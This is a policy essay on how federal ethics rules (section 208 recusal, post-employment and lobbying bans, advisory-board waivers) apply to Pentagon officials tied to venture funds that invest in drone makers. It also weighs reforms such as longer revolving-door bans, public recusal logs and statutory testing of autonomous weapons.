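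### One partner's career under the rules

Suppose a partner at a venture fund becomes an under secretary of defense with a vote in senior review. Her old fund owns 5 percent of a drone maker, and she keeps 2 percent of the fund's carried interest. Federal law bars private pay for government work, but it lets officials stay in a former employer's profit-sharing plan. Carried interest earned on the fund's ordinary terms may be allowed on similar grounds. She still has a conflict to manage, even if her share never pays anything, because the regulations define a financial interest as the potential for gain or loss.

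When the drone maker bids for a contract, Section 208 requires her to stay out of the matter. She might gain only about $20,000 if the contract added $100 million to the company's value, but the regulations make the size of the gain irrelevant, and the exemption for small holdings does not cover private companies. She would also have to stay out of senior review of that company's drone. The Pentagon could give her a waiver or, if recusal would keep her from doing her job, order her to sell her stake, normally within 90 days.

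Now suppose she gave up the carried interest before taking office. Section 208 no longer stops her. The general regulation on former employers may not either, because her former employer is the fund and the party to the contract is the drone maker. The regulation would treat the drone maker as a former employer if she had sat on its board during the past year, but it would not clearly require her to step aside if another partner held the seat. Section 1117 may close this gap for two years, because it covers effects on a former employer's finances, not only matters in which that employer is a party.

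Next, the defense secretary asks her to help change senior review. If she still has the carried interest, section 208 may bar her from drafting an exemption for finished commercial drones, but she can probably work on a general revision of the directive. If she gave it up, she can very likely work on both from her first day. In a closely parallel example in the regulations, a former employee of a coal mine operator who received a special payment must stay out of decisions about that company's mine for two years, but may help draft legislation for all coal mines.

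The Pentagon then asks her to oversee a study of future drones. The official examples treat early feasibility work on a missile system as a matter affecting a class of companies, so section 208 could apply if the study were similarly focused. A study of everything American forces will need in the next war would be easier to defend as broad policy. If she still had the carried interest, she would need to consult an ethics official before reading the first draft.

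A partner who stayed at the fund and joined the study as a part-time adviser would face different rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), a special government employee on an official advisory committee may work on matters that affect a whole class of companies, including his own employer. The exemption covers the interest he has through his job, but not any stock he owns. In the official example, an engineer at a large contractor who joins a committee on the next generation of laser-guided missiles may need a waiver because he owns $20,000 of his employer's stock. Carried interest resembles ownership more than salary, so a salaried analyst at the fund could probably advise where a partner could not. Section 208 would not bind an adviser who worked for an outside organization that ran the study and had no government appointment.

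After two years, a partner at a second fund asks the under secretary whether she would like to join. If she says she will not discuss jobs until she leaves government, the regulations treat that as a refusal, and she can keep working on matters that affect the fund. If she says she would like to talk once the current review is over, she has begun to seek employment. She must then stay out of particular matters that would affect the fund's finances, and once real negotiations begin, she has three business days to report them. This distinction makes sense for ordinary job seekers, but it does little to stop an official from doing a favor in the hope of an offer that nobody has made yet.

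Suppose that in March, before this conversation, she personally approved a $50 million contract for a company that the second fund partly owns. She resigns in June. Under the Procurement Integrity Act, the company cannot pay her as an employee, director or consultant until the following March. But the fund can hire her in July and give her carried interest in the same company. She does not need a section 847 opinion unless a contractor pays her.

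Once she joins the fund, she can never contact the government on its behalf about the contract she approved. Section 207 also bars her from asking the Pentagon for any official action for a year, and section 1045 probably imposes a longer ban on lobbying it. During that time, she can tell her colleagues how the reviewers think and which companies are likely to pass. When the temporary bans end, she can lobby the Pentagon to loosen the review rules she helped write, because the permanent ban covers only matters that involve specific parties.

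### How often prosecutors use the law

TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of data on federal prosecutions, listed two section 208 cases across the whole government in fiscal year 2026 as of August. This could mean that officials obey the rule or that prosecutors seldom discover violations. Outsiders can't tell which, partly because an official can recuse herself simply by not taking part, and she need not file a written statement unless an ethics agreement or an ethics official requires one.

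### Longer bans

The reform Congress has considered most often is a longer wait before officials can join the industry. A 2023 bill would have banned the largest defense contractors from hiring senior officials, tightened the Pentagon's lobbying ban and widened recusals. *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door*, an anonymous article, reports that the bill proposed four-year waits and died in committee. The bill's section titles describe the hiring ban as applying to "giant defense contractors," so it would have left out most startups and nearly all funds. If the bill had passed, it might have made jobs at funds relatively more attractive.

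The evidence on longer bans is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that they barely changed officials' leniency, while Tenekedjieva found that insurance commissioners became stricter under tighter laws. Eliet-Doillet's study of startups suggests that the existing ban at least blocks access while it lasts.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the laws are designed. A ban that starts at a certain salary gives people a reason to stay just below it. Congress could tie the ban to duties instead, so that anyone who votes in senior review, approves a test plan or classifies a weapon would have to wait, whatever their salary. This would also cover the mid-level staff who decide whether a weapon reaches the senior officials.

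Opponents say that longer bans drive away good people. Crawford (2025), in *What ‘Revolving Door’ Laws Really Accomplish*, summarizes research on state legislators by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues and notes as side effects that incumbents stayed longer and more of them ran unopposed. Long legislative careers have both benefits and drawbacks. At the Pentagon, where senior appointees often leave quickly, longer service could make officials more careful. But people would have to accept the job first, and a founder might not.

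### Limits on coming in

*Closing the Reverse Revolving Door* (Davis, 2024), written when Davis was a law student at Howard University, proposes barring contractors' employees from senior or contracting posts in government during their employment and immediately afterward. The law now relies on recusal for such people, and a former executive can oversee programs in which their old company competes.

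His main example is Melvyn Paisley, who spent 28 years at Boeing before he became an assistant secretary of the Navy in 1981. Paisley steered contracts and sold confidential information. He was the most senior official caught in Operation Ill Wind, an investigation that led to convictions of nine government officials, 42 consultants and executives, and seven companies.

The Paisley case offers only limited support for the proposal. In Davis's account, the companies he favored included Martin Marietta and Sperry, not his former employer, Boeing. A rule against helping Boeing would not have covered those companies, and bribery was already a crime. A complete ban on hiring from contractors would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded many honest engineers. The studies of SEC lawyers and agency heads found no sign that people from the private sector are more lenient toward industry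 as a group. A shorter waiting period for the few posts that vote on weapons or choose suppliers would do less harm than a general ban. The rule would also have to name investment firms, because a partner at a venture fund is not a contractor's employee.

### Covering funds and general policy

Congress could close the gap for funds by extending the pay ban and section 847 to any firm that owns a substantial part of a contractor. The definition of "substantial" would need to exclude index funds and pension funds, which own shares in nearly every large listed contractor but raise little concern about influence on the Pentagon. A threshold such as a 5 percent stake and a board seat would cover most venture firms that lead investments in military startups, though some firms would probably restructure their holdings to stay under it. The rule could also make it harder for startups to find experienced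 officers whose advice improves their products.

Changing the particular matter test would do more for autonomy policy. Congress could declare that any change to the rules on approving, testing or classifying autonomous weapons counts as a particular matter for Pentagon officials. An official with a stake in a drone maker would then have to sell the stake, get a waiver or stay out of work on the directive. The regulations already treat trucking standards this way.

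The usual objection, that an expansive rule could leave nobody to make broad policy because nearly everyone has some interest in it, makes sense for tax reform but is much weaker for autonomous weapons. Few career officials or officers own shares in private drone companies, and the exemptions for small public holdings would still protect those with ordinary savings. The rule would not restrict people who had already sold their stakes unless Congress also extended the rules on former employers to policy.

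### Recusals and advisory boards

A public log of recusals would let reporters check whether officials kept their promises to stay out of a company's business. It would name the official, the company and the date of each recusal. For secret programs, the Pentagon could give the names to the defense committees instead. The log would be useful for contracts, but it would not cover policy decisions that the law does not require officials to recuse themselves from. It might also embarrass honest officials, since those most careful to recuse themselves would have the most entries.

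For advisory boards, the simplest improvement would be to publish every waiver automatically. In November 1989, Congress passed a version of section 208 that required agencies to send copies of waivers to the Office of Government Ethics, which had to make them public unless they involved classified information. The following May, Congress replaced it with the present system, in which members of the public must request waivers. If Marc Andreessen has a waiver for his work on the Defense Policy Board, a member of the public would have to know to request it.

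A stricter version would bar anyone with a stake in a private weapons company from advising on autonomous weapons, with no waivers. The boards would then lose the knowledge of most founders unless they invited founders to testify in public. Congress could also apply section 208 to people who direct a Pentagon study through an outside organization, so that the recusal requirement would not depend on how they were appointed.

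### Rules that bind whoever holds office

Ethics rules are meant to control officials' motives by restricting their finances. They can't do much about an official who sincerely shares the industry's outlook, or about a defense secretary who appoints only people who want faster approvals. Independent tests and statutory limits restrict the decision itself, so they work the same way whether an official is corrupt, captured by industry or mistaken.

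Congress could give the operational testing office a minimum budget, a director with a fixed term, and authority over every autonomous weapon, including cheap ones. A weapon could not reach combat units until the office had published its test results or, for secret systems, sent them to Congress. The Senate committee's draft would already put the senior review process into law.

These measures have drawbacks. Tests take time, and an enemy may adapt faster than Congress can amend a statute. Lawmakers can correct mistakes through the annual defense policy act, but companies can also lobby for exemptions each time. A law that repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it would leave officials with most of the discretion they have now.

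Statutory limits would also depend on how a service classifies each weapon, and neither a recusal rule nor a testing law would necessarily reveal that decision. Congress could require the services to send every classification, with the reasons, to the testing office and let its director object. That would add paperwork for simple weapons, but a second office would review the step where one official's choice is now hardest to see.
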